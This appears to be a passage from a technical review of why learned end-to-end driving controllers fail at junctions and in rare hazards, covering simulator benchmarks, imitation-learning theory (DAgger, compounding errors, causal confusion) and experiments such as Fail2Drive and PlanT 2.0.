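WA-JEPA misses some turns because it barely uses the left or right command it receives. At T-junctions, swapping the command changed the direction of its plan by less than one degree, whereas UniAD and AutoVLA changed theirs by about 80 degrees. WA-JEPA could probably learn to turn without relying on the command, because the car's past motion already shows the turn in 78% of the turns in NAVSIM's training set. Even with the command set to "straight", it followed the recorded turn on 279 of 300 NAVSIM test samples.

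DrivoR uses the command mainly at low speed. It approached the HUGSIM junctions where it missed the turn at a median of 8.6 metres per second, faster than human drivers, who have usually slowed down by then. When Gao and colleagues reran 110 of the missed turns with the reported speed set to 2 metres per second, DrivoR turned on 63 of them and passed 33. Raising the reported speed by the same amount instead produced only one pass.

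The turn results don't include failures at traffic lights. In a separate count on Odyssey, which excluded Alpamayo 1.5, the controllers ran 32% to 59% of the red lights they encountered.

### The advantage of a familiar benchmark

Controllers do best on the benchmark their developers used for training or for reporting results. Five controllers have such a benchmark, including a policy that Gao and colleagues trained themselves. On average, these five pass 64% of turns on their own benchmark and 36% on the other two. The gap is widest on AlpaSim, where the three controllers developed on it pass 54% to 76% of turns and the other four pass at most 19%.

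Familiarity may not explain the whole gap. Each simulator renders particular cameras, so a controller trained with a different arrangement gets reconstructed views with missing areas. On Odyssey, up to 40% of Alpamayo 1.5's wide-angle view was black, and up to 62% of UniAD's rear view. UniAD also ran without its input for the car's own motion, as in the set-up HUGSIM's developers use. With that input switched on, its overall AlpaSim score rose from 0.119 to 0.213. The very low pass rates in the table therefore partly reflect how badly a controller drives with an unfamiliar sensor set-up.

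Odyssey is the fairest comparison because none of the controllers was developed on it. No released controller passed more than 41% of Odyssey's turns. HUGSIM is the weakest for ranking them because its 99 turns are at only 22 locations. Only four of the 21 pairs of controllers differ by more than chance would explain.

### A few degrees at the junction

Every controller except AutoVLA passed from some starting positions and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the HUGSIM turns. AutoVLA did so on 69%. Heading on the approach to the junction didn't predict which drives would fail. At any distance before the entry, the failing car was further from the human's heading than the passing car in 42% to 63% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Five metres past the entry, it was further off in 82% of pairs.

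Gao and colleagues tested whether a heading error can cause a failure by rotating the car on the spot at the junction entry, in turns that a controller normally passes. They tested garage and their own policy on AlpaSim, and WA-JEPA on HUGSIM.

| Change to the car at the entry | garage: turns failed | Their own policy: turns failed | WA-JEPA: turns failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
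| 4 degrees towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 6 degrees towards the inside | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4 degrees towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

A rotation of 4 degrees in the bad direction caused between a fifth and a third of the turns to fail. The samples are small, and for garage, 3 failures in 17 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 43%. The bad direction differed between controllers, so there isn't a single shared mechanism.

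As a control, they shifted the car sideways by 5 centimetres, which caused one failure in 176 runs. This is a much smaller disturbance than the rotation, because a car that is rotated 4 degrees and doesn't correct will be about 70 centimetres off after 10 metres. The control shows that tampering with the simulation doesn't by itself cause failures, but it doesn't show that position errors are harmless.

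The reverse experiment is more convincing. They started with turns that a controller had failed and rotated each of its plans by the car's current heading error, measured against the human's path. The median correction was 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. It rescued 36 of the 71 failed turns: 7 of garage's 10 on AlpaSim, 9 of their own policy's 19 on AlpaSim, and 20 of the 42 Odyssey turns that three controllers had failed by running wide.

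Repeating the runs with rotations of the same size in random directions rescued only 3 of 71 turns. The correction therefore worked because it rotated the plans in the right direction, and disturbing them was not enough. Correcting the car's sideways position as well rescued no additional turns. Since the method requires knowing where a human drove, it can diagnose a failure but can't prevent one on the road.

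Whether a policy passes also depends on the program that follows its plans. Gao and colleagues took 12 Odyssey turns that their own policy drove cleanly and replaced Odyssey's path-following program with one similar to AlpaSim's. The policy then passed only 6, because the new program carried out more of each steering correction and the car cut corners. A turn can fail because of how a plan and a path-following program interact, even when neither is faulty alone.

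### Could the rendering be to blame?

Distorted images are an alternative explanation, which Gao and colleagues tested on AlpaSim by giving garage real and rendered images from the same recorded positions inside junctions. Garage produced 4 wrong plans in 182 cases with one kind of image and 5 in 182 with the other. Rendering therefore had no visible effect at those positions, but that is also where it should be most accurate.

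A second measurement partly fills that gap. In turns that failed, the car was typically 0.23 to 0.52 metres from the human driver's recorded path when it first made a wrong plan, depending on the simulator. In turns that passed, the car was typically 0.81 to 0.86 metres away. If distortion far from the recorded path had caused the failures, the wrong plans would probably have started further out. Slight distortion close to the path remains possible, and nobody has repeated these turns with a real car.

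Gao and colleagues also gave controllers the turn command earlier, gave them a more accurate route, and had them plan more often. Each change rescued at most two more turns than a comparable dummy change. The effect of entry speed is still unclear. Limiting it to the human driver's speed rescued 5 of 17 failed turns for their own policy, compared with 1 of 20 for the dummy change.

### Retraining a lane-keeping system

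If controllers fail in positions they reach through their own driving, training on those positions should help. Gao and colleagues tried this with the network from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system built to keep a car in its lane. They left the image-processing part unchanged and trained about 5% of the parameters.

In the first stage, the network learned from recorded human drives. In the second, it drove through AlpaSim scenes that were not in the test, and a program with access to the map labelled each position it reached with a path back to the lane. This is a form of DAgger, whose theory the next section covers. The share of AlpaSim turns passed rose from 19% to 51% after the first stage and to 76% after the second. The share passed also rose overall from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although the network had not trained in either simulator.

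The second stage also added hand-written speed rules. Removing them lowered the overall AlpaSim score but didn't measurably change the share of turns passed. Leaving out the examples from the policy's own driving lowered that share by 9, 14 and 15 percentage points on the three benchmarks. So those examples account for part of the improvement, but the first stage, which used ordinary recordings, also contributed a good deal.

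The starting point was low, because openpilot isn't designed to turn at junctions. Its lead over the other controllers on Odyssey comes mostly from reaching junctions that the others don't. On the 46 turns that every controller reached, it passed 47% and garage passed 57%, a difference that chance could explain. Its training data overlapped with 68 of the 100 Odyssey scenes. Gao and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the overlap, but their test could only have detected a large benefit.

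They next tried recovery data, a common remedy in which the training program pushes the car off course and teaches it to return. The retrained policy handled 23 of 27 AlpaSim turns that included a deliberate push, compared with 14 for a control policy trained equally long without the new data. On ordinary turns, it did no better than the control on any of the three benchmarks, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower.

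The policy had learned to return to the lane by following the navigation route instead of the visible road. This causes failures on Odyssey, whose routes often lie metres outside the lane at corners. Of 12 turns that the original policy drove cleanly, the new one drove 2 cleanly with Odyssey's route and 11 with an accurate one.

Deliberately shifting the route during training reduced this dependence, and two policies trained this way passed 8 and 9 percentage points more Odyssey turns than before. But when Gao and colleagues trained the control for longer with no new data, it improved by 5 points, and none of the policies trained with shifted routes clearly beat it. That control came from a single training run, so shifting the route could still have a small benefit.

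### Emergencies

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when another driver does something dangerous, which everyday turns don't show. Their three tests were modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. They rebuilt 14 recorded scenes with a neural network that renders new views, then added a car positioned to collide with the controller's car in about four seconds if the controller kept its speed and steering. The added car was stopped in the lane, approached head-on, or crossed from the side. In the head-on test, braking could only soften the impact, so the controller had to steer away.

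They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes and scored each run as

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4\,\max(0,\,1 - v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ the impact speed if the controller does nothing. UniAD and VAD collided in 89% and 93% of runs, according to Gao and colleagues. Ljungbergh and colleagues found that both controllers still perceived their surroundings accurately in the rendered images, which suggests that most of the problem lay in planning. Both had trained on nuScenes, a collection of normal drives without crashes, and so had little opportunity to learn emergency manoeuvres.

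Newer controllers do better on the same benchmark, but they still crash often. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports collision rates of 12.2% for SparseDrive and 19.2% for DiffusionDrive, after both were trained on extra emergency scenes generated for them. The figures of 89% and 93% therefore no longer describe the field.

NavSafe-∞, a benchmark from Yuxin Bao and colleagues, covers a wider range, with 280 scenarios of 28 kinds based on real driving logs. Each test replays two seconds of the recording before the controller takes over, and the surrounding traffic reacts to the car to some extent, according to *AutoAgent0* (2026). Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports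 one of the weaker results, a 29.4% success rate for a controller called ReCogDrive-IL.

The lead of 19 percentage points doesn't by itself show that hand-written rules plan better than learned planners. If the rule-based planner is privileged, like PDM-Lite, part of its lead comes from perfect perception. It also fails in 19% of the scenarios, so explicit rules still leave many of these emergencies unsolved, unless some are impossible to pass.

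## What theory predicts about crashes after imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a driving policy on recordings of what an expert did in the situations the expert reached. When the policy drives, its own actions determine what it sees next, so it can reach positions that no recording contains. Since 2010, researchers have proved that this can cause anything from almost no harm to errors that grow exponentially, depending on the assumptions.

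### How one mistake can spoil a whole drive

Divide a drive into $T$ steps, with one decision by the controller at each. Suppose that in situations the expert would reach, the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that it never recovers: after its first mistake it is somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong too. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of bad steps is therefore

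$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives this informal argument for a theorem that Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. The theorem covers any cost between 0 and 1 per step:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

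Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. The factor of one half is gone because $\varepsilon$ is now an average over the drive, and the mistakes might all come at the start, where each one affects the most steps.

A controller that makes ten decisions per second takes 600 steps in a one-minute drive. Suppose it errs once in 100,000 decisions. If each error affected only its own step, the controller would average 0.006 bad steps per drive. If it never recovers from an error, every later step is also bad, and the average rises to about 1.8, or 300 times as many. Doubling the drive to two minutes quadruples that average to about 7.2. The theorem's upper bounds for the two drives are 3.6 and 14.4 bad steps.

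The quadratic growth applies to the time spent driving badly. The chance of making any mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$, which is 0.6% for one minute and 1.2% for two. If a crash ends the drive and counts once, the extra crash risk from imperfect imitation therefore grows at most linearly with the length of the drive. This guarantee is still weak because it treats every mistake as a possible crash.

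For some tasks, the number of mistakes does grow quadratically with the length of the sequence. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. A slip makes all the following items wrong until a second slip puts them right. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sequence of 1,000 items, the program makes about 284 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if slips did not affect later items.

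### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert drives first, and the training program fits a policy to the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the policy reached. The program adds these situations and actions to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats the process. If the policy tends to drift towards the kerb, the data soon contain many positions near the kerb, each with the steering that leads back to the lane.

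How much this helps depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself then satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound is linear in $T$. For example, if a wrong action adds at most two seconds of bad driving, then $u=20$, and the bound is 0.12 bad steps for the one-minute drive from the earlier example and 0.24 for the two-minute drive. DAgger finds a policy that meets this bound, plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. But the achievable $\varepsilon$ may be higher than before, because the policy now has to match the expert in a wider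 range of situations.

The value of $u$ is set by the worst action in any situation the policy reaches. An expert can correct a drift of 30 centimetres in a moment, but perhaps nobody can prevent the crash once the car has pulled out in front of a lorry. If the policy reaches even one such situation, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left in the drive, which makes the bound quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that DAgger can't improve on plain imitation in the worst case. The theory supports DAgger most strongly for errors such as drifting out of a lane, and least for errors that leave no time to react.

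Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track with no barriers. A simple linear controller steered five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Training it on more laps by a human player didn't make the car fall off less often, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the car never fell off.

Gao and colleagues retrained the openpilot network in a simulator, using a privileged planner that could label every position without risk. On a road, someone has to let an imperfect policy drive far enough to make its mistakes. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on drone control, mentions versions of DAgger in which a human expert or a learned safety policy decides when the expert takes over. Taking over early is safer, but the data then lack the situations the policy would have reached.

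### The case against the quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell's bound assumes the worst about everything that happens after a mistake. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a different analysis removes much of the pessimism. Behaviour cloning is their term for plain imitation from recordings, with no further questions to the expert. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the network could in principle copy the expert exactly, and that training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy then falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

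$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of complete recorded drives, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that training can choose from, and $R$ the range of the total reward for a drive. If every step earns up to one point, $R=T$ and the bound is linear in $T$. If only a crash counts, $R=1$ and the length of the drive drops out altogether, provided that the recorded drives are as long as the ones to be driven.

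The proof uses the share of whole drives in which the policy ever differs from the expert, instead of the share of steps. The policy and the expert face the same situations until they first differ, so this share is the same whichever of them is driving, and nothing that happens afterwards can change it. Training can keep the share low even on long drives if one network makes every decision, as in the driving systems described above. Under these assumptions, no method that queries the expert during training, including DAgger, does better for every set of policies.

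Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game and found that longer episodes did not make the imitator noticeably worse. The imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so it could copy the expert exactly, which is rarely possible in driving. Human drivers also vary in how they respond to the same situation. With such experts, the number of recorded drives needed can grow quadratically with $T$ when every step contributes to the score, even if the expert answers questions during training.

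A camera-based policy may be unable to copy a privileged planner, because the planner reacts to objects that the cameras can't see. When no available policy matches the expert, some error is unavoidable. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that any objective based on predicting one next item at a time can multiply this error by a factor that grows at least linearly with the length of the sequence. They mainly study text generation, but behaviour cloning uses the same form of objective.

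*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) reports this growth in experiments with simulated walking figures. The experts knew the true state of the simulation, while the imitators received only the three latest observations. As the task lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, behaviour cloning's shortfall grew strongly and DAgger's grew less. The paper suggests that this happened because the imitators could not match the expert, not because they had too few demonstrations. This is a reason to restrict what the planner can see, as LEAD does, though simulated walking is quite different from driving in traffic.

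### Small steering errors

All these results except Song's experiments depend on how often the policy's action matches the expert's, or on how closely their action probabilities agree. Steering angles are continuous, so a learned policy practically never matches exactly. If a difference of a hundredth of a degree counts as a mistake, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bounds are useless. What matters instead is whether small errors shrink or grow. As an illustration, let $e_t$ be the car's distance from the expert's path and let

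$$e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+d$$

where $d$ is the new error at each step and $a$ describes how the car and the policy together respond to the existing one. With $d$ = 1 millimetre and $a=0.95$, the car never strays more than 2 centimetres. With the same $d$ and $a=1.05$, it is 2.6 metres off after 100 steps. Recordings of good driving reveal $d$ but say little about $a$, because the expert is hardly ever off the path.

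*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially even when the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well makes one of the two unstable. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually worked better than every learned policy tested.

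The theorem doesn't apply if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, and plain imitation then works well. This supports collecting recovery data, though that remedy had mixed results in tests by Gao and colleagues. Simchowitz and colleagues also avoided most of the growth in error with policies that commit to several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in robot manipulation, acting on a slightly old observation often gives the same benefit. A car that acts on old observations also brakes later, which is an obvious drawback in traffic.

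### From a bound to a particular network

Ross and Bagnell's upper bound means that the extra cost can't exceed $T^2\varepsilon$, but a given network's extra cost may be far lower. A lower bound proves that imitation goes badly on some tasks, but none of these papers shows that urban driving is one of them. Applying the formulas to TransFuser v6 would require its values of $\varepsilon$ and $u$, but developers usually report an average distance from the recorded path, which doesn't determine either.

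The theorems establish that low error on recorded drives can't guarantee good driving without further assumptions. The experiment by Gao and colleagues is more direct evidence that errors compound in actual driving networks, since correcting small heading errors fixed about half of the failed turns.

### Repeating the last action

A policy can also match the recordings by relying on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it, an error known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. That rule fits the recordings, but it fails on the road because the light comes on only after the network has braked.

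The previous action is a misleading cue of the same kind. Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian once a minute, for three seconds, and the policy makes ten decisions per second. The driver's action changes only twice in 600 decisions, when braking starts and when it ends, so a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 598 times, or 99.7% of the time. On the recording, its mistake at the start of braking lasts a tenth of a second, because the next frame includes the driver's real action. When the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so it never starts braking and hits the pedestrian.

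*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A policy that has learned to continue as before may also never set off from a standstill. TransFuser gets a car out of this state with a hand-written rule that makes it creep forward after 55 seconds.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in several games and control tasks by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, the policy with this extra input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. In some tasks it needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as the policy without it, and in others it failed completely. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared driving in the game GTA V with and without a record of the car's own past positions.

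| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The spreads overlap, so the collision figures alone are weak evidence. But the policy that predicted better also needed more interventions and covered only about half the distance.

Bench2Drive found that UniAD had low error on recordings but drove poorly. We would expect this result from causal confusion, but compounding errors can produce it too. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the suspected cue and see whether the plan changes, as in the experiments in the next section.

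Removing the cue doesn't always help. *Aero-VPA* withheld the last speed command from its drone's policy, and the policy relied on the measured speed instead. A car's speed likewise reveals whether it was braking, but the controller needs it. DAgger instead adds data that contradict the shortcut. When the policy has failed to brake, the expert's answer is "brake" even though the previous action was not. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with many subsets of its inputs, then used expert answers or trial drives to choose the best subset. In their tests, this took far fewer expert answers than DAgger.

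### Ten examples in ten million miles

Training minimises the average error over all recorded frames, so a situation influences the policy roughly in proportion to the number of frames it appears in. A hazard that comes up once per million miles would appear about ten times in ten million miles of recordings, and chance alone could easily make that five or fifteen.

At an average of 30 miles per hour and ten frames per second, those recordings contain 12 billion frames. If each hazard lasts five seconds, the ten examples fill 500 frames, or one in 24 million. If the policy's planned positions were wrong by 10 metres in every one of those 500 frames, the average error would rise by only 0.0004 millimetres. An improvement of that size in ordinary driving would therefore reduce the average error in training as much as learning to handle the hazard perfectly.

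Engineers can give rare frames more weight. Counting each of the ten examples a thousand times makes the hazard matter a thousand times more to the average, but the data still contain only ten streets and ten sets of road users, which a large network may memorise. But a network that has braked for many thousands of ordinary obstacles may also brake for a strange one, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that it will fail. How much driving improves with more data has to be measured, and those measurements appear later, with the remedies.

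For still rarer hazards, the data may contain no examples to give more weight to. If the events occur independently, the chance that ten million miles contain no example is as follows.

| The hazard occurs once per | Expected examples | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10 million miles | 1 | 37% |
| 100 million miles | 0.1 | 90% |

Each such hazard is negligible alone, but there may be many kinds. If there were 1,000 kinds that each came up once per 100 million miles, a car would meet one every 100,000 miles on average, and about 900 of them would be missing from the recordings.

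## Experiments that isolate the causes of the remaining crashes

To find out why a controller crashes, researchers can change one thing and see whether the crashes change with it. In CARLA, they have altered the scene in front of the car, and they have also retrained the network differently and run the same test again.

### Pairs of routes that differ in one element

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of short routes in Town 13. Each pair consists of a standard CARLA route and a copy with the same road, starting positions and traffic but one changed element. For example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, or the cones at a construction site are missing. There are 17 kinds of change, and the rules forbid training on any of them. If a controller passes the standard route but keeps failing the altered one, the changed element is causing the failures.

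Seven learned controllers each drove every route three times. Four of these, TransFuser++, SimLingo, HiP-AD and UniAD, appear in the results above. The other three are TCP, a small network with one front camera; Orion, which is built on a language model; and PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives the true positions of objects instead of images. An extended version of the rule-based planner PDM-Lite drove the same routes.

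| Driver | Success on standard routes | Success on altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| PDM-Lite, extended | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

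The learned controllers' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, and their average success rate went from 63% of routes to 48%. The rule-based planner PDM-Lite still passed 95.3%, so nearly all the altered routes can be driven. The researchers had extended PDM-Lite to handle the new situations, so its result doesn't show that hand-written rules cope well with surprises.

TCP's driving score on the standard routes is 24.7, which is lower than its success rate. This shouldn't be possible if every clean route earns 100 points. Leaving TCP out changes the average drop only slightly, to 23.3%, so the overall result doesn't depend on it.

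The controllers also fail many of the standard routes, so some of their failures on the altered routes would probably have happened without the changed element. TransFuser++ fails 21.5% of the standard routes and 38.9% of the altered ones, so the changed element accounts for slightly less than half of its failures on the altered routes. For PlanT 2.0, the failure rates are 15% and 42%, and the share is almost two-thirds.

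### Braking transfers better than steering

To compare the kinds of change, Gerstenecker and colleagues combine driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) into a harmonic mean:

$$HM=\frac{2\cdot DS\cdot SR}{DS+SR}$$

It is 0 if no run succeeds and 100 if every run is clean. For the four controllers that do well on the standard routes, it changed as follows.

| What the altered route requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
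|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring something irrelevant | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% |
| Slowing or stopping for something altered | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% |
| Steering around an altered obstacle | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% |
| A new kind of behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% |

The controllers mostly still braked for objects that looked different. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to label the long-legged animals as pedestrians and draw the bounding box around their legs. Covering part of a stop sign with snow or stickers made no difference to three of the four controllers. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognised the signs, but its stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA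 penalises.

Whether SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 braked depended partly on what kind of vehicle took the right of way at a junction. They collided more often when it was an ordinary car than when it was an emergency vehicle. CARLA's standard version of this scenario always uses an emergency vehicle, and the networks had apparently learned to expect other cars to give way.

Steering around obstacles transferred much less well. When unfamiliar objects blocked the lane, the harmonic mean was 22.8 for TransFuser++ and between 11 and 12 for the other three. Many of the new objects came from the same source as CARLA's usual ones, so a difference in graphical style is unlikely to be the main explanation. In one example, the obstacle is visible in TransFuser++'s LiDAR data, but the network draws no bounding box around it and fails to avoid it.

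CARLA's construction sites consist of a large warning sign and a group of cones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33.2 to 0 and SimLingo from 75.7 to 56.1. When they removed the cones and left the sign, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0, although it received the sign's true position. They conclude that TransFuser++ had learned the standard site's pattern in LiDAR data. The comparison with SimLingo is weak evidence for this, because the two systems differ in much more than LiDAR and TransFuser++ already failed most of the unaltered sites.

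With 17 kinds of change, each has only about six pairs, or 18 runs per controller. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 100 to 0 even in a sample this small, but it could explain smaller differences. UniAD's score for steering around obstacles rose by 84% on the altered routes, from about 7 to 13.

### Blocked roads, walls and people in the lane

The largest drops came when the car had to do something the training data rarely or never showed. In one test, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one crash, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

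In another test, a wall stands across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four controllers' scores fell from about 100 to 0. In one case, SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in it. But the photograph can't fully explain the failures, because the controllers also failed at the one-fifth of walls that show no road. In addition, TransFuser++ has LiDAR, which measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 receives no images.

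When a small group of pedestrians walked along the lane, the controllers often came too close and hit them when the group paused. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of runs. It slowed down, but the text it generates before each plan often described a car or cyclist that did not exist.

The text a driving model generates can change how the car drives. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo repeatedly on Bench2Drive with and without text generation. Generating text improved driving on 14.5% of routes and made it worse on 23.6%, with no clear effect on the rest. Some routes probably ended up in the wrong group by chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that a written explanation makes a plan safer.

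In all three Fail2Drive tests, the standard route is the same road without the hazard. A score near 100 on that route therefore means only that the controller can follow an empty lane. The drop in score when the hazard is added reflects both the hazard's difficulty and its unfamiliarity, so it isn't directly comparable with the drop for an altered construction site.

The controllers mostly kept following the lane when they met something they couldn't interpret. Gerstenecker and colleagues say a car should stop or wait in that situation, and they call this missing response fallback behaviour. This describes the crashes well, but the tests don't establish why the fallback is missing. One way to find out would be to add some blocked roads to the training data and test the retrained network on other kinds of blockage.

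### Failing with the true positions

PlanT 2.0 lets researchers separate perception from planning because its input is a list of nearby objects, each with a class, a bounding box and a speed, together with a coarse road map, points along the route and the speed limit. *PlanT 2.0* reports experiments that edit this input and examine the resulting plan.

In one experiment, a construction site was moved from the car's own lane to the opposite one, but the planned path still swerved as if the site were in the way. In another, the car was moved closer to an obstacle in its lane, so it needed to change lanes more sharply. The planned path kept its usual angle and ran into the obstacle. PDM-Lite, which supplied the training data, changes lanes in almost the same way every time, so the network had seen few alternatives.

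In four other scenes, oncoming traffic prevented the car from passing an obstacle. PlanT 2.0 correctly planned to wait, but when the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. PDM-Lite starts to turn only when the road is clear, so in the recordings the road is always clear when the car is turned. The network had learned to use the car's angle as the signal to go. This is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that works in the training data but has no bearing on whether the action is safe. Causal confusion, described in the previous section, is one form of it.

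Another shortcut involves a parked car that pulls out. PlanT 2.0 planned to slow down as it approached, even before the parked car moved. But within 6 metres of the parked car, it planned to drive at 36 km/h with that car still in front of it. CARLA times the parked car's move by the approaching car's speed, so braking early delays the move and creates a situation that never occurred in training.

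PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive its own speed as an input, because in preliminary tests that input led to causal confusion and worse driving. It appears to infer its speed from the speed limit instead. In a scene with a crossing pedestrian, raising the limit from 50 to 120 km/h moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian. A car already moving slowly may therefore ease off the brake to match the stopping pattern it has learned.

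Most of these tests show a plan for a single scene but don't let the car carry it out. Fail2Drive later confirmed the dependence on cones in closed-loop driving. It also showed needless swerves around a construction site beside the lane and a mailbox on the centre line.

Poor perception can't explain such failures. PlanT 2.0 gets exact positions and uses the same steering and speed controllers as PDM-Lite. Yet its normalised driving score on the Town13 test is 28.6, compared with 61.6 for PDM-Lite, even though PlanT 2.0 trained in that town. TransFuser++, which also trained there but has to perceive the scene for itself, scored 4.9. Perception may account for much of the difference between the two networks, but most of the gap between PlanT 2.0 and PDM-Lite must come from what PlanT 2.0 learned to do with its input.

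That input is accurate, but it leaves out roadside fences, which PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit when oncoming vehicles strayed into its lane. It also leaves out stationary pedestrians, because the car would otherwise stop and wait for a pedestrian whom CARLA moves only when the car comes closer. If Fail2Drive kept this filter, pedestrians who paused in the lane disappeared from the input, so collisions with them are not evidence about planning. The construction site without cones is a cleaner test because the warning sign stays in the input.

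PDM-Lite's driving style also causes some collisions. It passes obstacles with very little room, which is safe for a program with exact positions and an exact plan. PlanT 2.0 reproduces the plan with small errors and sometimes scrapes the obstacle, usually by returning to its lane too early. PlanT 2.0 also trained only on successful drives, and after a collision it often plans to keep accelerating, which causes further impacts.

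### An expert that reacts to what the student can sense

Nguyen and colleagues investigated whether a privileged planner's extra knowledge makes it a bad teacher for a network that drives from sensors. They made three cumulative changes to TransFuser++. Each score is an average over three trained networks, reported with the spread between them.

| Version | Longest6 v2 driving score | Bench2Drive driving score |
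|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, trained on PDM-Lite's driving | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| Trained on the LEAD planner's driving instead | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Target point enters the network earlier | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

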